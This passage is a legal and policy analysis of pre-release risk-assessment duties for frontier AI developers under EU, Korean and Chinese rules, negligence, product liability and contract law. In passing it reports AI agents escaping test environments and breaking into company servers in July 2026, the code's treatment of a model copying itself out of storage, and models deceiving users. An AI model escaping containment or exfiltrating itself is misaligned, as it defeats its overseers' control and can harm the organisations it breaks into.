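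To analyse the risks, the company gathers outside information such as records of past incidents, and tests the model with methods that are at least state of the art. The tests must include open-ended exploration, because a fixed list of questions may miss behaviour that nobody expected. The company then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It may express this estimate as a number or a rating such as "moderate".

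Independent external evaluators must normally take part in the risk assessment. The wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives two exceptions, for a model that is similarly safe to one that has already complied with the code and for a company that can't find a qualified evaluator.

To decide whether the four listed risks are acceptable, the company defines measurable tiers for each one based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must explain why its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin in case tests have underestimated the model or someone defeats a safeguard. It may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

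Safety measures, such as filtering the model's inputs and outputs or opening access gradually, must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. For security, the company must plan for outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It must also plan for threats from inside, which under the code include an AI model copying itself out of storage. The security commitment does not cover a model less capable than one that anyone can already download.

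The company writes a Model Report for the AI Office with its test results and a detailed justification for going ahead, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The report must contain at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can see what the model did without relying only on the company's summary.

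### What must be complete before release

The code has three deadlines around the date on which a company places a model on the market:

1. At least two weeks beforehand, the company must have given final approval to its safety framework. It must also do this within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model.
2. Before release, it must complete the full assessment, conclude that the risks are acceptable and put in place any safeguards on which that conclusion depends.
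3. By the time of release, it must give the AI Office the Model Report. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided that it promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead.

If the company later makes a deliberate change to the model that undermines its justification, it must update the report and the underlying assessment before releasing the change.

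So the AI Office may first see the completed assessment on launch day, and the developer doesn't have to wait for its response. California's rules are similar, though the AI Office receives far more than a public summary.

The standard is also more demanding than California's. Signatories of the code set their own risk tiers, as developers in California do, but they must justify them, and the AI Office can reject the justification. For example, it could object that a company had set its threshold for biological risk too high for any realistic model to reach. It is unclear how often the Office will challenge a developer's judgement, and it has far less experience of building frontier models than the companies have.

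### The legal position of signatories and non-signatories

A developer can refuse to sign the code but must still comply with article 55. Following the code is one way to show compliance, though even full adherence is not conclusive evidence.

Signing the code makes supervision simpler. According to the guidelines, the Commission will focus on whether a signatory follows the code, and it may treat implemented commitments as a reason to reduce a fine. A company that opts out of one chapter loses these benefits for the duties that chapter covers.

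A company that does not sign the code must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the code, and warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The code is likely to influence even companies that reject it, because officials will use it as the point of comparison.

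The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. No Chinese developer was among the original signatories.

Harmonised standards would change this arrangement. These are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Under article 55, developers may rely on the code only until such a standard is published. A company that complies with the standard then gets a presumption of conformity, which means the Commission must accept that it has met the duties the standard covers unless evidence shows otherwise. Signatories of the code get no such presumption. A weak standard could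 do more damage than a weak code, because it would make a poor assessment harder to challenge.

### What the digital omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. It delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most of these systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

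The omnibus gave developers of frontier models no such delay, and it left the computing threshold in article 51 and the four duties in article 55 unchanged. Previously, the AI Office and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, a body of national representatives, assessed whether a code of practice was adequate. The omnibus gave that task to the Commission. Since the AI Office is part of the Commission, this mainly reduces the Board to an advisory role.

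### Whether the Act covers models in testing

The break-ins of July 2026 showed that the Act is unclear about models not yet on the market. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a developer places a model on the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model excludes prototypes at that stage. But article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development, and the Commission's guidelines define the model's life cycle as starting at the main training run.

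A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing. But the Act will apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. This is hard to reconcile with the Act's text. A developer places a model on the market by supplying it for distribution or use, and a model that breaks into a company's servers has not been supplied to anyone.

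The Commission has a better argument about models that a developer later releases. By then the duty clearly applies, and an assessment that ignored a dangerous episode during development would be incomplete. The exemption also doesn't protect tests on a model already on sale. The Commission's argument is weakest for the research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Signatories of the code have also promised to assess risks during development, but they can argue that a voluntary code cannot extend the statute. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question.

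If the Act does apply, the July incidents were probably reportable. A signatory to the code has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. It has two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The American statutes would probably not have required a report of the July incidents.

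### Enforcement since August 2026

Articles 53 and 55 have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, require a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, far more than any of the American statutes allows.

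The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks called technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these as the office's "first tool of choice" and says the office may use its formal powers where they are not enough.

The European Commission first used its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act within a month of gaining them, sending formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It asked some developers, which it didn't name, about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The requests are legally binding, and the Commission can fine a company that gives incorrect,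 incomplete or misleading information.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins, including whether these had affected organisations in the EU. It received replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not fined any developer under these rules.

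Timing could complicate a fine, because the break-ins that the two companies disclosed in July happened before the Commission had the power to impose one. The duties already applied, but under the guidelines, fines will apply to providers "who are not fully compliant" on 2 August 2026. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found a failure that continued after that date, such as a risk assessment that still left out how the company contained its tests.

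In AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, says that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. She also sees a clear danger that companies under competitive pressure will release products they have not tested enough. Her office can act on such a concern only after release, because the Act doesn't require its approval beforehand.

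Outsiders have a limited role in enforcing the AI Act. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the AI Office's general complaints tool excludes breaches of articles 53 to 55. Businesses that build on a model can complain about its developer, and people who work with a developer can report it anonymously. An injured member of the public would have to rely on other laws, such as the EU's product liability directive.

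### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 covers AI systems trained with more computing power than a threshold set by government decree. The decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the same as in the American statutes, and adds conditions about how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety and basic rights. Operators of the systems covered must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life cycle, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

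The duty in article 32 covers a system's whole life cycle, so it should include the period before release. But the article sets no deadline tied to the launch and does not require the ministry's approval, so the developer decides whether to go ahead. The Act also applies to conduct abroad that affects South Korean users or the country's market, and large foreign companies must appoint a local agent, who submits the results for them.

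The Korean Act's penalties are very small, and a missing assessment does not by itself lead to a fine. The ministry must first investigate and order the company to correct the breach. Only if the company ignores that order does it face a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000). The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The order matters far more than the fine to a frontier developer, because the ministry can require the developer to stop the conduct that breaks the law.

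### What China requires before a service opens

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since 15 August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, regardless of model size. They do not apply to companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there, so they do not cover a developer's internal use.

Article 17 applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes any general chatbot. The provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Separate rules from 2018 require it to submit the assessment before the service goes online, while the rules on algorithms allow ten working days after launch for the filing. Although the written rules describe a self-assessment followed by a filing, in practice the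 Cyberspace Administration of China and its local offices review the material and test the service, and a company can't open it to the public until they accept the registration. The administration had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Services that use an already registered model go through a lighter local procedure.

TC260-003, a 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, describes the assessment. The company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. When it tests the model on a random sample of at least 1,000 of them, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

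These are the most precise pass marks in any of the laws discussed here, but most of them apply to what a model writes. The listed risks include subversion of state power, discrimination, and infringement of privacy or intellectual property. A model could meet every pass mark and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. If a foreign service doesn't comply, the administration can have it blocked.

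| | European Union | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission | 10²⁶ operations, plus further conditions | Most public generative AI services, regardless of size |
| Required before release | Risk assessment and mitigation, with exact deadlines in the code | Life-cycle risk assessment, with no launch deadline | Security assessment and, in practice, accepted registration |
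| Who decides on release | Developer | Developer | Cyberspace Administration |
| Main sanction | Fine of up to 3% of turnover; restriction or recall | Corrective order, then a fine of up to 30 million won | Suspension or blocking of the service |

The EU could give its regulator more influence over releases, without copying China's approval system, by requiring developers to submit the Model Report 30 days before release. The AI Office would then have time to read it, ask questions and warn a company that it was likely to be in breach. Developers would still decide whether to release a model, but they could no longer submit the assessment on the day of the launch.

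## Negligence and product liability

The statutes on frontier models let governments fine developers, but they do not compensate victims. A person harmed by a model has to rely on negligence or product liability, two older bodies of law that apply to AI developers without new legislation. Under negligence, people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product, in some cases even if the manufacturer was careful.

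Neither negligence nor product liability law allows a claim merely because a developer skipped its risk assessment. Both penalise the omission indirectly, after someone has suffered harm, and usually only if a proper assessment would have made a difference.

### The four elements of negligence

A claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage of a kind the law compensates. Suppose a developer releases a model without testing its hacking ability, a criminal uses it to disable a hospital's computers, and a patient dies.

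The patient's family could probably establish a duty. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, an influential summary of American case law, anyone whose actions put others at risk of physical harm must take reasonable care (Mukherjee and Chang, *Operational Agency*, 2026). In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of the app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, became intensely attached to one of its chatbots and killed himself. A federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that the company had arguably owed a duty, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the company could control.

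Courts are less receptive to claimants whose connection to the injury is indirect. According to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*, a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts against social media companies over children's mental health.

To prove breach, the family would have to show what a reasonable developer would have done. Courts often compare the burden of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. Since the leading developers all test for hacking ability, a developer that ran no test at all would be in a weak position. A limited assessment would be much harder to challenge, because the family would have to say which further test was necessary and why.

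Causation is usually the hardest element to prove. The family would need evidence that a competent assessment would have revealed the danger, that a reasonable developer would have responded by adding a safeguard or delaying release, and that this response would have prevented the attack. The developer could reply that the criminal would have used a rival's model instead. California law bars the developer from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026).

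The law clearly compensates for a death like the patient's, but not for many other losses. In 2019 the Supreme Court of California rejected negligence claims by businesses that had lost income when a gas leak emptied a Los Angeles neighbourhood, because they had suffered no injury or property damage. A shop that lost a week's sales when an AI-assisted attack took down its payment provider would face the same objection. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes a similar limit in New York, where a federal court dismissed product liability claims over gambling addiction because the claimants had no physical injury.

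### Why a missing assessment is not enough

A negligence claim requires damage, and exposure to risk alone does not count. If a developer releases an untested model and it causes no damage, nobody can sue in negligence, however reckless the release was.

Even after an injury, American courts generally do not treat failure to test as a wrong in itself. In *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare* (1999), a case about breast implants, a California appeals court rejected an independent duty to run long-term tests when nobody knew what those tests would have found. The claimant has to connect the failure to test to a defect, a missing warning or some other careless act.

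A manufacturer can't escape liability by staying ignorant. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and expected them to test their products as thoroughly as the dangers warranted. If a reasonable developer would have discovered that the model could help someone make a pathogen, a court can treat the actual developer as though it knew.

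Skipping tests can also increase a damages award. Courts have awarded punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, against manufacturers that knew of an increased risk and failed to carry out adequate safety studies (Rinkerman, 2026, *Is Your AI a “Guilty Party” in Civil and Criminal Cases?*).

Claimants occasionally try to stop a release. In May 2026, the parents of Sam Nelson sued OpenAI. Nelson, who was 19, had died of an overdose after asking ChatGPT about combining drugs. CNA reports that his parents asked the court for damages and for a pause in the rollout of ChatGPT Health, a service that gives personalised health advice. They too could ask for this only after an injury from an earlier product.

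### Industry custom and *The T.J. Hooper*

In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Virginia towards New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver. The tugs' owners argued that most tug companies did not supply radios, but a federal appeals court held them liable in 1932. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is often reasonable, but held that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device. He wrote that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) explains the result by comparing the cost of a radio with the value of the lost cargo.

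The trial judge had found that almost all tug crews used radios, so Hand could have decided the case on custom, but he chose a broader ground. Under his approach, now the general rule in American negligence law, following industry custom is evidence of reasonable care and departing from it is evidence of carelessness, but neither is conclusive.

Voluntary practice can raise the legal standard for AI developers. When several companies publish frameworks that commit them to testing for biological and cyber risks, a claimant can use the documents to show that the tests are known, practicable and affordable. A claimant could use this evidence even against a company that signed none of the voluntary commitments. Kierans and colleagues argue that the NIST risk management framework already has potential legal weight for this reason.

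If a developer breaks the rules in its own framework, the framework is also evidence against it. However, courts generally don't treat a company's internal policy as the legal standard, because that would penalize companies for promising more than the law requires.

Industry custom can also keep the standard of care from rising. If every leading developer releases models on the day it finishes its assessment, each can point to the others as proof that this is normal. *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia defamation case, shows how well this defence can work. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because Walters had offered no evidence of what procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have used, while OpenAI's expert had called its efforts to reduce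 errors "industry-leading". The court also rejected the argument that releasing a model known to make mistakes is negligent in itself. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, warns that a market leader like OpenAI in effect sets the industry standard and so will probably always meet it.

The court in *Walters* judged care by the skill normally found among "members of its profession". Courts apply a similar standard to doctors, and it gives custom far more weight than Hand did. Even in medicine, a court sometimes finds customary practice negligent. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington held eye doctors negligent for not giving a woman in her early thirties a simple pressure test for glaucoma, although the profession did not routinely test patients under 40. The test was cheap and harmless, and the disease could cause blindness. Few courts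 have followed the decision.

Hand's rule is the better fit for developers whose models cause physical harm, because these developers have no licensing body or settled professional training, and their practices are only a few years old. But a judge won't reject an industry's custom without expert evidence that a better practice was available, and many of the people qualified to give that evidence work for developers or depend on them for access to models.

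### When breach of a statute proves carelessness

Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a claimant can avoid some of the argument about reasonable care by showing that the defendant broke a safety law. The law must be designed to prevent the type of accident that occurred, and the victim must belong to the group it protects. In the classic case, *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), New York's highest court held that driving a buggy at night without the lights required by statute was negligent in itself. In California, such a breach creates a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut. The claimant must still prove that the breach caused the harm.

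Claimants have already used the doctrine against AI companies, though they relied on criminal laws. The judge in *Garcia* allowed a claim based on a Florida law against sexual conduct with children online. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that four of the eight suits described in a motion against OpenAI relied on California's ban on deliberately encouraging suicide.

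California's SB 53 could serve the same purpose, because it leaves other legal claims intact. Suppose a developer's framework requires a filter against biological weapons, the developer releases the model without it, and an attacker uses the model to kill 60 people. The statute addresses this danger, and the filter could have prevented the deaths. A breach of the duty to publish would be far less useful, since publishing a summary on time would rarely have prevented an attack. Someone hurt in a small incident would also struggle to rely on the statute, because it addresses catastrophic risks.

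Compliance with a safety statute is evidence of reasonable care but normally not a complete defence, so a developer that follows a weak safety framework can satisfy SB 53 and still be negligent.

### Whether a model is a product

Strict product liability, which does not depend on carelessness, applies only to products. The Restatement defines products mainly as tangible goods distributed commercially. According to McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), the prevailing view is that software is not a product. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in court filings, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

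The judge in *Garcia* treated Character.AI as a product for claims arising from defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims arising from the ideas or expression in it. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. Goldman argues in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the distinction between the app and its expression is illusory, because nobody can describe the defects without discussing what the app does.

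The distinction between a product and information is also difficult to apply to frontier risks. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to a mushroom guide whose readers had eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants, because the claim was about the information in the book. A developer whose model explained how to make a nerve agent would rely on that case in its defense. An AI agent that breaks into a hospital's network is much less like a book, since the agent itself does the damage.

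In *Garcia*, the judge also let the mother proceed against Google as a component manufacturer, because she alleged that the company had built the underlying model and helped integrate it into the app. Goldman fears that this reasoning could make any model developer strictly liable for what others build with its model.

Claimants may not need to win this argument. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, although the court had declined to extend product liability to them. The judge upheld the verdict in June, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the claimant regardless of its content (Mondaq, *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*). Meta expects to win on appeal.

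### Defective design and the state of the art

Most claims about a model's behaviour allege a defective design or an inadequate warning. Under the Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting it made the product unreasonably unsafe. That alternative might be a filter, a narrower release or a different training method. California also allows claimants to argue that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, whose 16-year-old son killed himself, make that argument, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

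Proving an alternative design may be easier for AI than for cars, because developers often train several versions of a model and compare them. If Claude Mythos 5 injured someone, the claimant could point to the version that Anthropic trained with extra exercises in respecting obstacles. Anthropic's own tests would allow a comparison, but the difference in scores was small and might not show that the alternative would have prevented the injury.

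Developers can argue that nobody could have known of the danger, or feasibly avoided it, when they released the product. This is the state-of-the-art defence, and its exact form varies between states. It is plausible if no existing test would have revealed the failure, but weak if other developers had already published one that would have. A developer that didn't look for problems will also have little evidence of what was discoverable.

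On 3 August 2026, the Supreme Court of California limited claims about safer alternatives in the *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*. Patients alleged that the drug company Gilead had delayed a safer HIV medicine to protect sales of an older one, but did not allege that the older drug was defective. The court rejected the claim and expressed "significant doubts" that a manufacturer could be negligent over a product without a defect, according to Mondaq's *No Duty To Innovate*. It worried that juries would use hindsight to judge decisions that had been reasonable at the time. Legal Newsline's *Manufacturers can’t be sued for not rushing ‘better’ products to market* reports that Justice Kruger wrote a separate opinion, joined by two colleagues. *No Duty To Innovate* explains that her opinion left room for some negligence claims that do not depend on a defect.

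The ruling makes it harder to sue a developer merely for having a safer model in the laboratory, but it doesn't protect a developer whose released model was defective. In California, claimants who can show that a release process was careless may now also have to identify something wrong with the model.

### Where the cases against AI companies stand

| Case | Alleged harm | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
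| *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, federal court, Florida | Suicide of a 14-year-old | Most claims survived a motion to dismiss in May 2025; settled in January 2026 |
| *Walters v. OpenAI*, state court, Georgia | False accusation of embezzlement | Judgment for OpenAI without trial in May 2025 |
| ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, state court, California | Suicides and other psychological harm | Court coordinated twelve cases in February 2026 |
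| *Lyons v. OpenAI*, federal court, California | Man killed his mother and himself | In April 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the suit as a duplicate of a state case |
| Florida State University suits, federal court, Florida | Mass shooting | OpenAI asked the court to dismiss amended claims in November 2026 |

None of these rulings decides whether a developer tested its model enough. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true, so *Garcia* established only that the claims could go ahead. Coordination puts similar suits before one judge without deciding their merits.

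Testing is nevertheless central to the newer suits. The claimants in the coordinated California cases allege that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without adequately testing how its tendency to agree with users would affect them, according to National Law Review. The eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 also allege insufficient safety testing. Iowa brings a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). If one of these cases reaches trial, the parties will have to produce evidence about what a reasonable assessment contains.

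### The revised EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, whether the user downloads it or accesses it online. Member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, which did not mention software. The new directive exempts free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

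A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but need not prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Only individuals can claim. They can do so for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, or loss of data, but not for property or data they use only professionally. In the hospital example, the patient's family could sue but the hospital could not. If the developer is outside the EU, the family could instead sue the product's importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU.

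The directive makes it easier to prove a case against a company that holds most of the evidence. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant documents, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. Claimants will argue that article 55 of the AI Act sets such requirements. If courts agree, a developer that skipped the assessment required by article 55 could have to prove that its product was not defective.

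A developer can escape liability by proving that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect when the product went on the market or while the developer still controlled it. The Court of Justice interpreted similar wording in the old directive in 1997 and held that the most advanced accessible knowledge counts, whatever the usual practice in the industry. A developer therefore can't escape liability by showing that neither it nor its competitors ran a test, if accessible research showed how to run it.

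It is less clear what counts as discovering a defect in a model whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. Developers will say that the specific failure was unknowable. Claimants can cite a 1995 decision by Germany's highest civil court about a mineral-water bottle that exploded because of a tiny crack. The court rejected the defence because the danger was well known, even if nobody could have detected that particular crack. On that reasoning, a developer that knows its models sometimes deceive users could not rely on the defence merely because it missed one instance. However, a court might distinguish a flaw in a single bottle from one in the design of a model. Member states may also keep or introduce exceptions to the defence under certain conditions.

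The directive leaves negligence to national law. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier, but abandoned it in early 2025.

### Criminal users, huge losses and slow courts

The worst harms from frontier models would often involve a criminal, and courts are reluctant to hold one person liable for another's crime. OpenAI relies on this reluctance in the suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where the gunman had consulted ChatGPT. It argues that it isn't liable for criminal use of factual information (Field 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*) and that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

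A third party's crime does not automatically protect the defendant, though. Under the Restatement, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably enables someone else's wrongdoing. Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm by third parties if their security was inadequate. The EU directive likewise does not reduce a manufacturer's liability because a third party contributed to the damage. Foreseeability should be fairly easy to prove for biological weapons and cyberattacks, since developers name them as the main risks in their own frameworks, but it is harder to prove when a user asks ordinary questions about guns.

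Liability also gives a company no extra reason to prevent damage beyond what it can pay. A company with $50 billion in assets loses everything whether it causes $50 billion in damage or $5 trillion. Insurance can cover only part of the gap. American law caps the liability of nuclear operators, which ensures quick payment up to the cap but, as Kierans and colleagues note, does not limit the actual damage. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed adding punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal a risk of something much worse. This would make developers pay for the danger while they still can, but the US Supreme Court has held that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, which would limit the effect.

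Courts are also slow compared with developers. *Garcia* took about 15 months from filing to settlement and produced no ruling on the merits. Sam Nelson's parents sued a year after his death, over a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI had already withdrawn. Companies do change their behaviour in anticipation of lawsuits, but this deterrent works best for harms that recur, such as suicides, and poorly for a catastrophe that has never happened. For such risks, negligence law cannot replace a statute that applies before release.

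### The risk that assessments become evidence

A careful assessment creates a record of what the developer knew. In *Garcia*, the mother relied on concerns that Google employees had raised internally by 2021 about people reading too much into a chatbot's words. The judge held that such allegations could support an inference that Google actually knew the product was defective. Goldman objects that Google may have since fixed the problem, a possibility the court could not consider at that stage.

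Another complaint, described in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), also uses a developer's safeguard as evidence against the developer. It alleges that OpenAI's automated system flagged a user for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and closed his account, and that an employee restored it the next day. The user's former girlfriend, whom he had been stalking, says that OpenAI therefore knew he was dangerous.

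Company lawyers might conclude that it is safer to test less, write less down, or send assessments through the legal department to keep them confidential. This is a drawback of relying on liability, but testing less also carries legal risk. A court can judge a developer by what it should have known, and a jury may punish a refusal to look. Good records also help a careful defendant, as OpenAI's evidence did in *Walters*. Records are most damaging to a company that found a serious danger and released the model anyway.

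Legislators could reduce developers' incentive to stay ignorant of risks by making the assessment compulsory and shielding part of it from use in court. American aviation law offers a model. It bars claimants from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in suits for damages but lets them prove the underlying facts. An AI statute could similarly keep employees' frank opinions about a model out of court but let victims use the test results. Protecting the results too would deprive victims of the evidence they most need to prove what the developer could have prevented.

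## Contracts, procurement terms and undertakings to public authorities

A contract can require a developer to assess risk by a fixed date, and the other party can sue immediately if the developer misses the date, whereas a negligence claim requires that someone has already suffered harm. The parties can also name the tests, the tester and the result that must delay a release. The main weakness is that the people most at risk from a frontier model are usually not parties to the contract.

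### Who can enforce a contract

In American and English law, a promise generally becomes a contract when someone gives something in return for it and both sides intend to be bound. The Seoul commitments do not meet these conditions. If a developer made the same promise to a bank as part of a $10 million licence, the bank could enforce it.

The doctrine of privity normally limits a contract's rights and duties to the parties. If an attacker used a developer's model to disable a hospital, the hospital could not sue under the developer's contract with a bank and would have to rely on negligence or product liability.

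The main exception is for third-party beneficiaries. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), the Supreme Court of California held that an outsider can enforce a contract only if the outsider would benefit from it, a motivating purpose of the parties was to provide that benefit, and the lawsuit would be consistent with the contract's aims and the parties' reasonable expectations. An employee who had sued her employer's payroll company lost because the employer had hired the company for its own convenience. English law has a simpler test, set by a 1999 act, under which outsiders can enforce a term if the contract expressly says so and identifies them, individually or as a class. Commercial contracts routinely exclude the act.

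American courts are especially reluctant to let members of the public enforce government contracts. In *Moch v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928), a water company had contracted to supply a city's fire hydrants but failed to provide enough pressure during a fire. New York's highest court held that the owner of a burnt warehouse could not sue on the contract, because the city had not meant to make the company answerable to every resident. If a city bought an AI model on condition that the developer assess its risks, residents probably could not sue over a breach of that condition unless the contract expressly gave them the right to do so.

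### Why damages are hard to prove

Contract damages aim to put the claimant in the position they would have been in if the contract had been performed. In *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent* (1921), a builder installed a different brand of pipe from the one the contract specified. The pipe was just as good, so the owner could recover only the difference in the house's value, which was close to nothing. A customer whose developer skipped a promised biological-weapons test has a similar problem, because the model drafts letters and writes code just as well without the test, so the customer can't easily show what the test was worth.

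A customer can make payment depend on receiving the assessment, or reserve the right to end the contract if the developer skips it. The contract can set a fixed sum for a breach, although American courts will enforce the sum only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss and not a punishment. The customer can also ask a court to order the developer to finish the assessment or hold back the model. Courts make such orders when money would be an inadequate remedy, as with a skipped assessment.

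### Government procurement clauses

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the US government, introduced a standard clause for large language models on 19 October 2026. The clause's first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required contractors to supply "existing commercial documentation" on request, including the technical documents developers publish with their models. A contractor whose developer had never assessed a risk could have replied that no such document existed. The draft would also have given contractors seven days to report a change that materially weakened a model's safety guardrails. It did not require anyone to assess a model before release.

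The final clause lets the government run its own automated assessments for safety and other factors and suspend use of the model "at any time", according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Suspension is a useful remedy because the government does not have to prove a loss. But the clause covers models the government is buying, which will often be on the market already.

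The clause applies only if the language model is a material feature of the purchase and government data goes into it or comes out of it, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). Where it applies, it can reach beyond the contractor. The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that businesses remain responsible when they build on a model they do not control, and advises them to update their supplier agreements. A duty to assess risk could pass from buyer to contractor to developer in the same way.

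Another advantage of procurement is that a developer's employees can help enforce the contract. Under the False Claims Act, the US government can recover three times its losses from a contractor that knowingly conceals the breach of an important term when it asks for payment. Employees can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds. If a federal contract required a pre-release assessment, an engineer who knew that the developer had skipped it and concealed this when asking for payment could sue without being a party to the contract.

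### Customers, cloud companies and investors

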